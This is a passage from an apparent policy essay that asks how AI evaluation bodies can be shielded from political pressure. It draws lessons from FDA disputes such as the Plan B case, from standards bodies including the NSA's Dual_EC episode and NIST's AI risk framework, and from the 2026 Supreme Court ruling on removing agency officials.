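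Ofcom publishes its code, gives broadcasters a chance to reply and explains its decisions, and these practices would suit almost any evaluation body. Testers can keep their test questions secret and still publish the rule and the reasons for a finding. A court could then compare the finding with the rule, as one did for GB News.

Those procedures would not have helped Kimmel, because the FCC never issued a finding about him. An evaluation body would also need rules on when it can open an investigation or demand an extra test, and how long each can take. If it had to give written reasons at the start and finish by a set date, a developer would have something to challenge before it had changed its model to avoid trouble.

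## What do drug agencies show about approval decisions?

Nobody can sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The FDA has to work to deadlines, explain its refusals and defend them in court, so a drug company has protections that ABC lacked when the FCC threatened it. Presidents and health secretaries of both parties have still tried to influence the FDA's decisions, and unusually good records of those disputes show how well the protections work.

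### How Congress limits the FDA's discretion

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires a company to test its drug's safety by "all methods reasonably applicable", and since 1962 it has also required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug works. The Act lists the grounds on which the FDA can refuse approval, such as too little information to judge safety, and the list does not include the politics of the company or its customers.

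A company can get the FDA to agree on a trial's design before enrolling any patients. The agreement covers the trial's size and its endpoint (the outcome it measures, such as deaths within 28 days). After the trial starts, the FDA can depart from the agreement only if the company consents or a division director finds in writing that an essential scientific problem has come up. This makes it hard for officials to change the standard once they know the results.

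The statistical standard is also familiar to everyone involved. The FDA has traditionally asked for two successful trials. A useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of succeeding in each by luck, so its chance of succeeding in both is

0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600.

Deadlines are a weaker protection. The Act gives the FDA 180 days to decide, but the usual goals are six or ten months, which the agency negotiates with the companies that pay its review fees. If the FDA misses the date, the drug isn't approved automatically, but the company can at least see that the decision is late.

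FDA doctors, statisticians and other specialists write separate reviews of each application, and the agency publishes them after it approves a new drug. For some drugs, a committee of outside experts also discusses the evidence in public and votes, though the FDA doesn't have to follow its advice. A company whose application fails gets a letter listing the deficiencies and can appeal to more senior officials, then to a federal appeals court.

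### Plan B under President Bush

Plan B is an emergency contraceptive that works best within 24 hours of unprotected sex, so the delay from having to see a doctor first can stop it from working. The FDA approved it as a prescription drug in 1999. In February 2001, 66 organisations petitioned the agency to let women of any age buy it without a prescription, and the manufacturer applied for the same change in April 2003. Legally, the FDA had to decide only whether buyers could use the drug safely and effectively by following the label.

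Much of the evidence about what happened next appears in *Tummino v. Torti* (2009), a ruling by Judge Edward Korman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York. On the day the manufacturer applied, FDA commissioner Mark McClellan discussed the application with a White House adviser. FDA staff normally propose advisory committee members, but this time the commissioner's office sent them names. A senior official testified that many of those named were active in the anti-abortion movement. The office said it wanted a "balance of opinion". The committee nevertheless voted 23–4 in December 2003 to recommend sales without a prescription or an age limit.

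Within weeks, before the reviewers had finished their work, senior officials told them that the FDA would refuse approval. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the new drugs office, testified that the acting deputy commissioner, Janet Woodcock, had said the White House was involved. Another director recalled Woodcock saying that a refusal was the only way to "appease" the administration's constituents. The reviewers supported approval when they completed their review.

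The FDA refused the Plan B application in May 2004, citing too little evidence about girls under 16. The two directors who would normally have signed the refusal letter disagreed with the decision and didn't sign. Steven Galson, acting head of the FDA's drug centre, signed instead, after telling a colleague he wasn't sure he could keep his job otherwise. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, later reviewed 23 applications of this kind that had gone to advisers since 1994. Plan B was the only one the FDA had refused after the advisers recommended approval.

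The manufacturer then asked to sell Plan B without a prescription to women aged 16 and over. By January 2005, Galson was ready to approve it for those aged 17 and over, but acting commissioner Lester Crawford took the decision away from him, and the review stopped for seven months. Two Democratic senators, Hillary Clinton and Patty Murray, blocked Crawford's confirmation until the health secretary promised a decision by 1 September. The Senate confirmed Crawford in July, and in August he postponed the decision again. The FDA finally allowed sales to adults without a prescription in August 2006. It had announced its change of policy the day before the confirmation hearing of Crawford's successor. The senators also applied political pressure, although they demanded a decision and not a particular result.

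In March 2009, Korman ruled that the FDA had acted in bad faith. He ordered it to let 17-year-olds buy Plan B without a prescription but sent the question of access for younger girls back to the agency. President Obama had just nominated new leaders for the FDA, and Korman thought they could be trusted to judge the evidence fairly.

### The 2011 override

The manufacturer, by then part of Teva, applied again with a one-pill version called Plan B One-Step. FDA reviewers examined new studies of whether girls understood the label and used the pill correctly. They concluded that the FDA should approve it for nonprescription use by "all females of child-bearing potential", and Commissioner Margaret Hamburg agreed. On 7 December 2011, Obama's health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, ordered her to refuse. No cabinet member had publicly overruled an FDA decision before, according to a *New York Times*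 report that Korman later cited.

Sebelius wrote that the studies didn't cover every age at which a girl could buy the pill. She noted that about 10% of girls can become pregnant by the age of 11.1, and that girls that young think and behave differently from older teenagers. Obama supported her, saying that a 10- or 11-year-old shouldn't be able to buy such a drug "alongside bubble gum or batteries". The Washington Times (2013) reported that the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group that usually opposed Obama, also took Sebelius's side. Many parents would share this worry, but the Act's test is whether buyers can use a drug safely, and Sebelius named no harm the pill would do to a young girl.

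On 5 April 2013, Korman, in *Tummino v. Hamburg*, ordered the FDA to remove the age limit and the rule that kept the pill behind pharmacy counters. He found that the FDA had told Teva its studies didn't need a minimum number of girls aged 11 to 13, so Sebelius had rejected the application for lacking data that the agency had waived. He also thought the group she was worried about was tiny. The United States had fewer than 200,000 11-year-old girls who could become pregnant, and fewer than 3% of girls under 13 were sexually active, which implies a group of at most about 6,000. Under the restrictions, millions of women had to find an open pharmacy and show identification. Korman quoted a medical journal that said a 12-year-old could buy a lethal dose of a common painkiller for about $11.

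### Which records showed political motive?

The 2009 ruling rested mostly on evidence from inside the FDA. Officials testified under oath about what their superiors had told them, and dated staff reviews showed that the decision came before the scientific work was complete. The GAO's comparison showed how unusual the refusal was, and the timing of later decisions matched that of two Senate confirmations.

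In *Tummino v. von Eschenbach*, the FDA tried to keep much of this out of the case by asking the court to stop the plaintiffs from gathering more evidence, or at least from seeking it from the White House (Pohorelsky, 2006). Courts rarely look beyond an agency's own file, but Judge Korman did so because the plaintiffs had already made a strong showing of bad faith.

There was much less evidence about Sebelius's motive. She gave the court no statement about it, and Korman cited no witness to a conversation between her and the White House. He called her motive "obviously political" because she had acted without precedent as an election approached, and because public health experts had seen her decision as political. Critics draw the same kind of inference about the 2026 export controls on Anthropic, and such an inference could be wrong.

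However, Korman also found the override unreasonable regardless of its motive, and he had stronger documents to support that finding. Hamburg had published a statement of her staff's conclusions. The health secretary had delegated such decisions to the commissioner in writing. The plaintiffs revealed the waiver of data on the youngest girls by submitting sworn declarations, including two from scientists who had worked on Teva's studies. The staff's written findings therefore did more to defeat the override than any proof of Sebelius's motive.

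The ruling also left open whether the health secretary must act through the commissioner. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quoted Hamburg as saying that Congress had given the secretary "the actual authority" in these matters. Korman thought the Act required the secretary to act through the commissioner. No higher court settled the question, because the government dropped its appeal.

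Teva could have challenged the override directly but never did. It told the court it was in "active dialogue" with the FDA. Korman could review only the FDA's rejection of the original petition, which came five days after the override. If campaigners and individual women hadn't sued, the government might never have had to defend its decision.

Teva benefited from the dispute for a while. On 30 April 2013, the day before the government appealed, the FDA let it sell Plan B One-Step on open shelves to customers aged 15 and over, while competing products stayed behind the counter. In his May 2013 order in *Tummino v. Hamburg*, Korman called this approval "sugarcoating" for the appeal. The FDA removed the age limit on 20 June, and the government dropped its appeal on 23 July, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Federal Judge Orders FDA to Broaden Access to Emergency Contraception*.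 Undoing the override had taken 18 months, and resolving the petition had taken more than 12 years.

### Two Covid decisions

On 19 March 2020, President Trump called the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine a possible "game changer" against Covid-19. Nine days later, the FDA used its emergency powers to let doctors give some hospital patients doses from a national stockpile. Those powers require only a reasonable belief that a product "may be effective" and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Rick Bright, who ran the federal office that had requested the authorisation, later alleged that his superiors had pressed him to promote the drug. The administration disputed his account.

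The FDA revoked hydroxychloroquine's authorisation on 15 June, after 79 days. Ten days earlier, the researchers running a large British trial had announced that 25.7% of patients who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of those who received usual care. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, but the results ruled out any large benefit. In this case the agency had cleared a drug that didn't deserve it, and the correction depended on a trial that the White House didn't control.

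In September 2020, the FDA drafted guidance that would require companies seeking emergency authorisation of a Covid vaccine to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose. This made authorisation before the November election very unlikely, and the White House held up the guidance for about two weeks. On 6 October, the FDA published the same conditions in briefing papers for its outside vaccine advisers. The White House cleared the guidance that day, and Trump called it "another political hit job".

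Trump's impatience was partly reasonable, since Covid was killing roughly 5,000 Americans a week. But Pfizer got its first results on 9 November and applied on the 20th, once it had the safety data, so waiting for those data probably delayed the application by less than two weeks. The wait let the public see that the FDA had applied a standard it set before anyone knew the results.

### Vaccines and priority vouchers, 2025–2026

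In February 2026, the FDA refused to review Moderna's application for a flu vaccine based on mRNA, the technology behind the company's Covid vaccine. Moderna had compared its product with a standard-dose flu vaccine, and the FDA objected that older people in the comparison group should have received a stronger one. The objection was scientifically serious, because American health officials recommend stronger vaccines for people over 65. But the FDA had earlier told Moderna in writing that the comparison was acceptable, though it preferred the stronger vaccine for that group. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., was also a well-known critic of mRNA vaccines, so people suspected a political motive.

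Moderna publicized the FDA's refusal to review its vaccine and quoted the agency's earlier advice. Eight days later, the company announced that the FDA would review the vaccine after all, under a revised plan for older people. Because Moderna had the earlier advice in writing, outsiders could see that the FDA had changed its position without anyone having to prove why.

The dispute over the FDA's priority vouchers concerned favouritism. In June 2025, FDA commissioner Marty Makary launched a pilot scheme that promised selected drugs a decision in one or two months. According to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), a drug qualified if it matched one of five national priorities, and a council of officials reviewed it. One priority was affordability, and some vouchers went to companies that had just agreed with the White House to cut prices.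 Lower prices are a legitimate public aim, but they have nothing to do with whether a drug is safe. A company that didn't want a deal could reasonably fear a longer wait for its drug.

Makary's defenders could point out that the evidence standard stayed the same and that patients benefit from faster reviews. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's new drugs office, thought the timetable was almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. Barrie (2026) reported in *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice* that experts repeatedly questioned how the FDA chose the voucher winners. The industry that stood to gain also wanted more openness, according to RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*. The Fulcrum's *FDA Changes Could Reshape Drug Approval and Safety* (2026), co-written by former FDA medical reviewer Michael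 Blum, warned more broadly that political meddling was eroding the agency's standards.

The FDA awarded 22 vouchers, but none after Commissioner Makary left in May 2026, 11 months after the scheme's launch. In November, the trade press reported that the agency had shelved the scheme, although the health department said the pilot was continuing. No court or appeal had stopped the scheme, so a later commissioner could start the awards again.

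Makary's FDA had also begun publishing its drug rejection letters, which it had long treated as confidential. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported that this seemed to have stopped too. The letters let outsiders compare a company's account of a refusal with the FDA's own reasons. But the FDA published them voluntarily, as CAISI does its reports, so officials could stop without changing any law.

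The FDA also needs enough experienced staff to write reviews that can withstand a challenge from a political appointee. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reported that the agency was still recovering from a mass departure of staff in 2025. In August 2026, Trump chose a White House aide, Heidi Overton, to lead the FDA, according to WTOP News' *Trump picks Dr. Heidi Overton, a top White House aide, to lead* (2026). The White House withdrew the nomination in November, and analysts cited in *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* (Gardner, 2026) didn't expect the withdrawal to disrupt the agency's work.

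### Why some corrections took days and others took years

The Covid guidance and Moderna disputes ended quickly because the FDA or the company already had a written standard and could publish it. In the hydroxychloroquine case, independent researchers produced a clear result on an endpoint that nobody could dispute. The Plan B petitioners also had strong evidence, but publicity alone didn't change the decision, and they needed a court to force the government to change it.

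Most of the FDA's safeguards were already in place during the Plan B dispute, and officials got around nearly all of them. The safeguards still created the records that later exposed the political interference. Officials overrode the reviewers, ignored the advisers' vote and missed the 180-day deadline for deciding on the application. The FDA also had 180 days to answer the petition, but the rule allowed a "tentative response" saying that the agency hadn't decided yet. The FDA sent one in September 2001 and took almost five more years to give a final answer.

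### Separating advice from decision in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates drugs for the European Union but doesn't license them. A committee of experts, mostly nominated by member states, gives a scientific opinion, and the European Commission makes the legal decision. The Commission nearly always follows the opinion, and must give detailed reasons if it doesn't. A company can ask the committee to re-examine an unfavourable opinion. The EMA publishes its assessments of both the drugs it recommends and those it rejects.

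The EU moved far more quickly in a dispute much like the one over Plan B. In November 2014, the committee recommended letting women buy ellaOne, another emergency contraceptive, without a prescription. The Commission agreed less than seven weeks later. EU law lets member states restrict contraceptives, so Hungary kept its prescription rule, and Poland brought one back in 2017. Women in those countries faced the same obstacles as American teenagers had. But it was clear who was responsible, because national governments had imposed the restrictions and the committee's scientific opinion remained unchanged.

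A separate committee doesn't protect the EMA from pressure over timing. In December 2020, the EMA brought forward its meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine by eight days after German ministers had publicly demanded faster action. It said it had received the data it was waiting for, which may fully explain the change.

### Is an opaque voluntary review worse?

The Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval for AI but thinks the White House's informal review is worse, because the FDA's process at least "guarantees due process". In the Plan B case, the FDA's rules let the petitioners prove political interference, but only after years of litigation, so "guarantees" is too strong.

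Cato's comparison is right about accountability, however. In the 2009 case, Korman had to decide whether pressure had made the FDA consider legally irrelevant factors, and he could do so because the Act specifies which factors are relevant. If a government keeps its criteria for AI models secret, a judge has much less to check its decision against.

It is less certain whether the informal system does more harm. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, while Plan B's age limits lasted for years. When every product needs approval, officials can block one by doing nothing. Under a voluntary system, a developer can normally release its model unless officials intervene. An approval agency could therefore abuse its power for longer and against more developers, even though outsiders could prove the abuse more easily.

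Cato's objection to both systems also leaves out the harm that approval can prevent. In 1960 and 1961, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly asked for more data on thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Her requests kept it off the American market until doctors discovered that it caused severe birth defects. Cato worries that officials will demand extra reviews for political reasons, but Kelsey used the same power to protect the public. The challenge is to keep that power while making officials justify how they use it.

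Cato wants Congress to write a law that covers only significant risks and limits what regulators can do. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval and argues that governments should seriously consider it for the most advanced models. But even this proposal lists several steps governments should take first.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, dose and group of people, so Korman could ask whether a teenager would understand the label. People use the same general-purpose AI model to write essays, fix software and ask about their health, and no single endpoint covers all of that. This difficulty comes from the model's generality, and AI tools with a narrower purpose can avoid it. *Certified Safe* notes that by May 2024 the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. A tool that looks for tumours in scans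 has a defined purpose, so testers can count how many it finds and misses.

Drug regulators compare benefits and risks that mostly affect the same patients. An AI model, by contrast, may help millions of users while helping one criminal attack a hospital's computers. No trial can show how much convenience for users would justify that risk to the hospital.

Rare harms are harder to rule out too. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a certain serious reaction, the true rate is probably below

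3 / 3,000 = 1 in 1,000,

with about 95% confidence. This works if future patients resemble those in the trial. But 3,000 failed attempts to misuse a model don't establish a similar limit, because attackers look for the one method that works and then share it. A developer may also update the model after the test, or users may connect it to new tools, whereas a pill's ingredients stay the same.

Drug approval is a better model for narrow capability tests than for evaluations of political answers. To find out whether a model helps novices carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure, testers can randomly assign volunteers to work with or without it, and decide in advance how to define success and where to set the threshold. With political answers, even experts who agree on the facts may disagree about what counts as a good result. If an agency had to approve a model's answers about abortion, for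 example, its reviewers would have no equivalent of a patient's recovery to measure.

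## What do standards bodies show about writing the tests?

A drug reviewer judges one product and knows which company made it, while a standards body writes a rule that other people will apply to products that may not exist yet. If a committee decides in January that a model fails when it complies with more than 5% of harmful requests, an official who wants to punish a developer in June has to use that number or explain why not. The committee still had to choose 5%, but it did so before seeing the developer's score. Setting the limit in advance protects developers less when the committee can guess who will fail. If everyone knows that open-weight models comply with about 8% of such requests, the committee knows that a 5% limit will fail them.

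### American rules for writing standards

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private non-profit that accredits the trade associations and professional societies that write standards. It requires them to let anyone with a direct and material interest take part. The voting body must balance the interests of groups such as producers and users. For safety standards, this usually means that no interest group has more than a third of the members. The accredited organisation must answer each objection in writing, with reasons, and show voters the objections it couldn't resolve so that they can change their votes.

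People who still object can appeal to the organisation and then to ANSI. But according to LIA's *Z136 Consensus Process*, which covers American laser-safety standards, these appeals can only be about procedure. ANSI approves how an organisation wrote a standard and takes no position on its content, so a committee that follows every rule can still write a bad test.

Since 1996, US law has required federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that uses its own standard must explain why. Circular A-119, from the White House budget office, defines these bodies by much the same features that ANSI requires. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) traces such requirements to antitrust law, trade law, procurement rules and custom.

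Under NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025), its computing laboratory follows ANSI's rules when it develops an American National Standard. Most of the laboratory's guidance, including its drafts on AI testing, goes through a simpler process in which NIST asks for public comments but outsiders don't vote on the result.

### Rules for laboratories and their accreditors

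ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including those from its owners, its funding and its staff's relationships. The laboratory must show how it removes or reduces each risk, validate its methods, and label opinions as opinions. When it declares that a product passes or fails, it must record its "decision rule", meaning how it allowed for uncertainty in the measurement.

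The same test result can pass or fail depending on the decision rule. If a model complies with 20 of 500 harmful requests, its measured rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.3% to 5.7%. With a threshold of 5%, the model passes if the laboratory considers only the measured rate, but fails if the whole interval must lie below 5%. Both rules are defensible, so a laboratory that could choose between them after the test could decide whether the model passes.

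Under ISO/IEC 17011, an accreditor that checks laboratories can't sell the kind of testing it accredits, and the people who assess a laboratory can't also make the final decision to accredit it. Accreditors from different countries also review one another. These safeguards give customers good reason to believe that a laboratory can carry out a particular test competently, but a competent laboratory will also apply a slanted test faithfully.

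### A suspected back door in an approved standard

Encryption relies on secret keys, which software makes with a random-number generator. An eavesdropper who can predict the generator's output can usually work out the keys. In 1998, X9, an ANSI-accredited committee for the financial industry, began writing a standard for these generators with help from NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA contributed a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual_EC for short. In 2006, NIST included Dual_EC and three other generators in its own guidance.

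Dual_EC uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*. It is easy to multiply a point by a whole number but practically impossible to work backwards from the result to the number. At each step, the generator has a secret number *s*. It releases most of the digits of one coordinate of *sQ*, then calculates its next secret number from *sP*. Whoever supplied the points could have chosen a number *d* in advance and set *P* = *dQ*. In that case,

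*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.

The NSA supplied the points. Someone who knows *d* can use one piece of output to compute the generator's next secret number and predict everything that follows. The generator withholds 16 bits of each output, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

Members of X9 learned of this possibility in 2005. The next year, researchers showed that the output was also slightly biased, so it failed a basic requirement for a random-number generator. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the possible back door at a cryptography conference, and the security writer Bruce Schneier publicised it in *Wired*. NIST replied that it had no evidence of anyone knowing the secret numbers and that it had "no plans to withdraw the algorithm". X9 approved its own version of the standard the same year, so ANSI's due-process rules didn't stop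 Dual_EC either.

In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described an NSA programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and influence technical standards. Within days, NIST told people to stop using the Dual_EC random number generator, and it removed the generator from its guidance in 2015.

### Why NIST ignored the warnings

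*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) contains the findings of the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, NIST's outside advisers, along with separate reports by seven experts. One of the experts, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door in Dual_EC. Ronald Rivest of MIT thought it almost certain. The NSA has never confirmed this, though its research director wrote in 2015 that the agency's failure to drop Dual_EC after the researchers' warning was "regrettable".

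NIST had no specialist in this kind of mathematics on its staff at the time, so it relied on the NSA's. When the bias in Dual_EC's output came to light, the NSA said it didn't need fixing, and NIST accepted that. Discarding more of the output would have removed the bias and made the back door impractical to use. NIST was reluctant to change the design partly because the Defense Department was already using it. Kelsey (2015), one of the NIST cryptographers involved, says in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that the editors ignored or played down outside criticism and that Dual_EC had a champion on the X9 committee.

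NIST had reason to trust the NSA. In the 1970s, the NSA had strengthened a US encryption standard against an attack that academic researchers hadn't yet discovered. But it had also argued for a shorter key, which made the same standard easier to break. NIST staff later told the reviewers that they had asked whether they thought Dual_EC contained a back door, when they should have asked whether to approve a design that could contain one.

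NIST added a method for generating new Dual_EC points that nobody could have rigged. But to get a product validated by NIST, a company had to include the NSA's original points, and Kelsey says nobody seems to have used the alternative. More than 50 validated products included Dual_EC, although that doesn't mean many customers used it. The accredited laboratories that test products for NIST validation had no reason to fail a product for containing what the standard required.

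### What the 2014 review changed

The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology urged NIST to hire more cryptographers, involve more outsiders and put itself in a position to reject the NSA's advice. Kelsey lists the changes that followed. NIST would name NSA staff as authors when they had helped write a document, instead of thanking them in the acknowledgements. It would publish the formal comments it received and its answer to each. It would consider algorithms from the NSA only after public analysis, and it would keep better records of how it made decisions.

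Rivest had asked for more, including a public written record of all communication between NIST and the NSA about standards. The law still required NIST to consult the NSA, as NIST noted when it announced the review's findings. Kelsey thought the procedural changes were mostly not enough to prevent a repeat and that NIST's culture also had to change.

NIST had already used a better process to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard. Between 1997 and 2000, it held an open international competition in which rival teams publicly attacked one another's designs. A Belgian design won. Users didn't have to trust the winners' motives, because many competitors had looked for weaknesses and had strong reason to report them.

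### Editing NIST's AI risk framework

The dispute over NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is about values, not suspected sabotage. Congress ordered the framework in 2020, and NIST published it in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, more than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, and NIST posted the feedback online. The framework covers fairness and environmental effects as well as security and reliability. One part advises organisations to prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when managing AI risks.

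On 23 July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The plan also said that AI bought by the government should reflect truth and not "social engineering agendas". The Republicans' 2024 election platform had made a similar complaint about President Biden's executive order on AI, which told NIST to extend the framework. The platform said the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology.

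NIST had not finished the revision by August 2026, more than a year later. It had posted a notice above *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) that a new version was in progress, but the old summary below the notice still called for "equitable" technology and discussed sustainability. NIST had changed some other instructions faster. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that a new agreement for researchers working with the AI Safety Institute no longer mentioned "AI fairness" and asked them to reduce "ideological bias".

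The critics of the original wording have a reasonable point about workforce diversity, since whom a company employs is politically contested and doesn't measure what its model does. NIST could reply that varied teams notice more risks, but it would need evidence. "Misinformation" is also a risky word in government guidance, because an official may have to decide what is true. Still, some false answers, such as a wrong polling date, are easy to identify, and deleting the word could make developers less likely to check for them.

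Critics on the left weren't satisfied with the earlier approach either. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, written about five weeks before the Action Plan, Oduro (2025) responded to the AI Safety Institute's change of name and mission by accusing the government of "cleaving off values altogether" and giving industry too much influence. But she also said that NIST had often dealt poorly with bias and discrimination under Biden. She had asked for every working group at the new institute to consider them. Instead, a proposed group on society and technology became one on safety and security, so putting fairness in a framework evidently didn't guarantee that anyone would test for it.

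The Action Plan's instruction was at least public, so voters know who gave it, whereas companies using Dual_EC couldn't tell what the NSA intended. But the instruction named the words to remove before NIST had asked the public whether they were useful. NIST could partly fix this by publishing a draft revision and the feedback it receives, as it did for the first version.

Changes to voluntary guidance can also have legal effects. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review may have a defence if it follows the latest version of NIST's companion guide on generative AI, or another recognised framework. A federal revision of the guide could therefore change what a company in Texas must do to qualify for this defence.

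### Who should write an AI test?

The Dual_EC case is a good argument against letting an interested party make choices that nobody else can check. It doesn't justify excluding that party altogether, because the NSA knew more about cryptography than anyone at NIST. AI developers likewise know their models best, and intelligence agencies know a lot about hacking, so both can propose tests. But an evaluation body needs staff who understand the proposals well enough to refuse them. Outsiders should also know who wrote each test, which is harder to disclose for the classified AI hacking benchmark, in which the NSA has a leading role.

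Full openness would work less well for AI than for encryption. A good encryption method stays secure when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret, but testers often have to keep AI benchmarks private. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a new NIST platform that grades models using exclusive data.

Felten thought NIST should have chosen new points for Dual_EC at random in a public ceremony. As a similar compromise, an evaluation body could have reviewers from different political sides approve a large, secret pool of questions, then use a public lottery to choose which ones each model gets. Testers then couldn't pick the questions most likely to embarrass a particular developer. The lottery wouldn't correct a slanted pool, so the choice of reviewers would still matter.

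### The costs of writing standards by committee

Careful standard-setting is slow. X9 took nine years to finish its random-number standard. NIST asked for encryption methods that could resist quantum computers in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. The long review was useful because outside researchers broke one of the remaining candidates in 2022 with an ordinary computer. But leading AI models change within months. European standards bodies missed a 2025 deadline for the technical standards that support the EU AI Act. That November, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late.

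Companies that can afford to send people to meetings also have an advantage. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit feared that a fire-safety association would approve plastic conduit in its model code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at the annual meeting, where it lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected an appeal, finding that the steel companies had got round the rules but hadn't broken them. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws could apply to this kind of vote-packing. ANSI's limits on each interest group would make vote-packing harder, but they don't help a charity or a small developer afford to attend. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found in 2025 that more than half the members of the main European AI standards committee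 came from companies or consultancies.

Technical wording can also hide choices about values. A hiring model might shortlist 300 of 1,000 men and 250 of 1,000 equally qualified women. A US guideline from 1978 treats a selection method as suspect if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of another's. Here the ratio is 83%, so the model passes. But a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, so the model would fail if a committee instead used a standard test of statistical significance. A committee that writes either rule into a standard is deciding how much inequality to accept, even though the rule looks like arithmetic.

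### AI testing standards in late 2026

International bodies have agreed on standards for managing AI, but they have agreed on much less about how to test it. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. Auditors can certify that a company follows the standard, but the certificate doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

NIST is still working on the vocabulary and methods. In November 2026, it invited comments on a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on how to measure uplift in people's ability to do harm. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term President Trump had ordered federal agencies to use for AI that September. In its announcement of the taxonomy, NIST (2026) says it will give the field "a common language" but refers to "SI systems" throughout, while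 most other countries still write "AI". The new term doesn't affect any measurement, but it shows how quickly a presidential instruction can reach a technical document.

Specialists also disagree about how to turn test results into an estimate of risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best methods. The EU's code of practice asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term, and California's law also leaves most of the methods open. An official enforcing such rules must judge each developer's method separately, knowing whose it is.

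## Can an evaluation body be independent of the government of the day?

Until June 2026, Congress could protect officials from a president who disliked their decisions by letting the president dismiss them only for causes such as misconduct. The leaders of dozens of American agencies had this removal protection. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down for the Federal Trade Commission, and the same reasoning probably applies to any body with power to block an AI model.

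### The ruling and the exception for the Federal Reserve

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair business practices. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and a 1914 law let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that law in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In March 2025, President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused them of no misconduct and said only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

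Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who can't answer for officials he can't dismiss. He relied heavily on a 1789 debate in which the first Congress accepted that the president alone could remove the heads of the new departments. The 1935 ruling rested on the assumption that the FTC exercised no executive power. Roberts rejected that assumption because the agency writes binding rules, judges companies itself and sues them for penalties that can run into billions of dollars.

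Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, pointed out that Congress had been creating such agencies for about 140 years. She thought some decisions shouldn't depend on who is "disfavored or owed a favor by those in office". She also argued that Congress had given these agencies great power because they were independent, and that the president would now get the power without the independence. Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared her worry about the president gaining that power. He warned that a company out of favour with the president's party might fend off one agency but not several acting together. He wants the courts to limit what agencies can do, because any president would have a reason to veto a law that took powers back.

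The same day, the Court refused by five votes to four to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, while her lawsuit continues. Trump had accused her of making false statements on mortgage agreements. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the majority held that "cause" for removal must suggest unfitness for the job and can't just mean that the president prefers someone else. Another firm, Mayer Brown (2026), notes that Cook was also entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a chance to respond and a deadline for doing so. But Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* points out that the Court didn't fully define "cause", so a president could try again.

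Roberts based the Federal Reserve's exception on history. The Fed follows the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses kept out of the president's control because even a suspicion of political interference with money could be disastrous. A suspicion that officials had doctored a safety test could also do a lot of damage, but an AI testing body has no predecessor from the country's early years, so it probably can't use this exception.

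### The democratic case for political control

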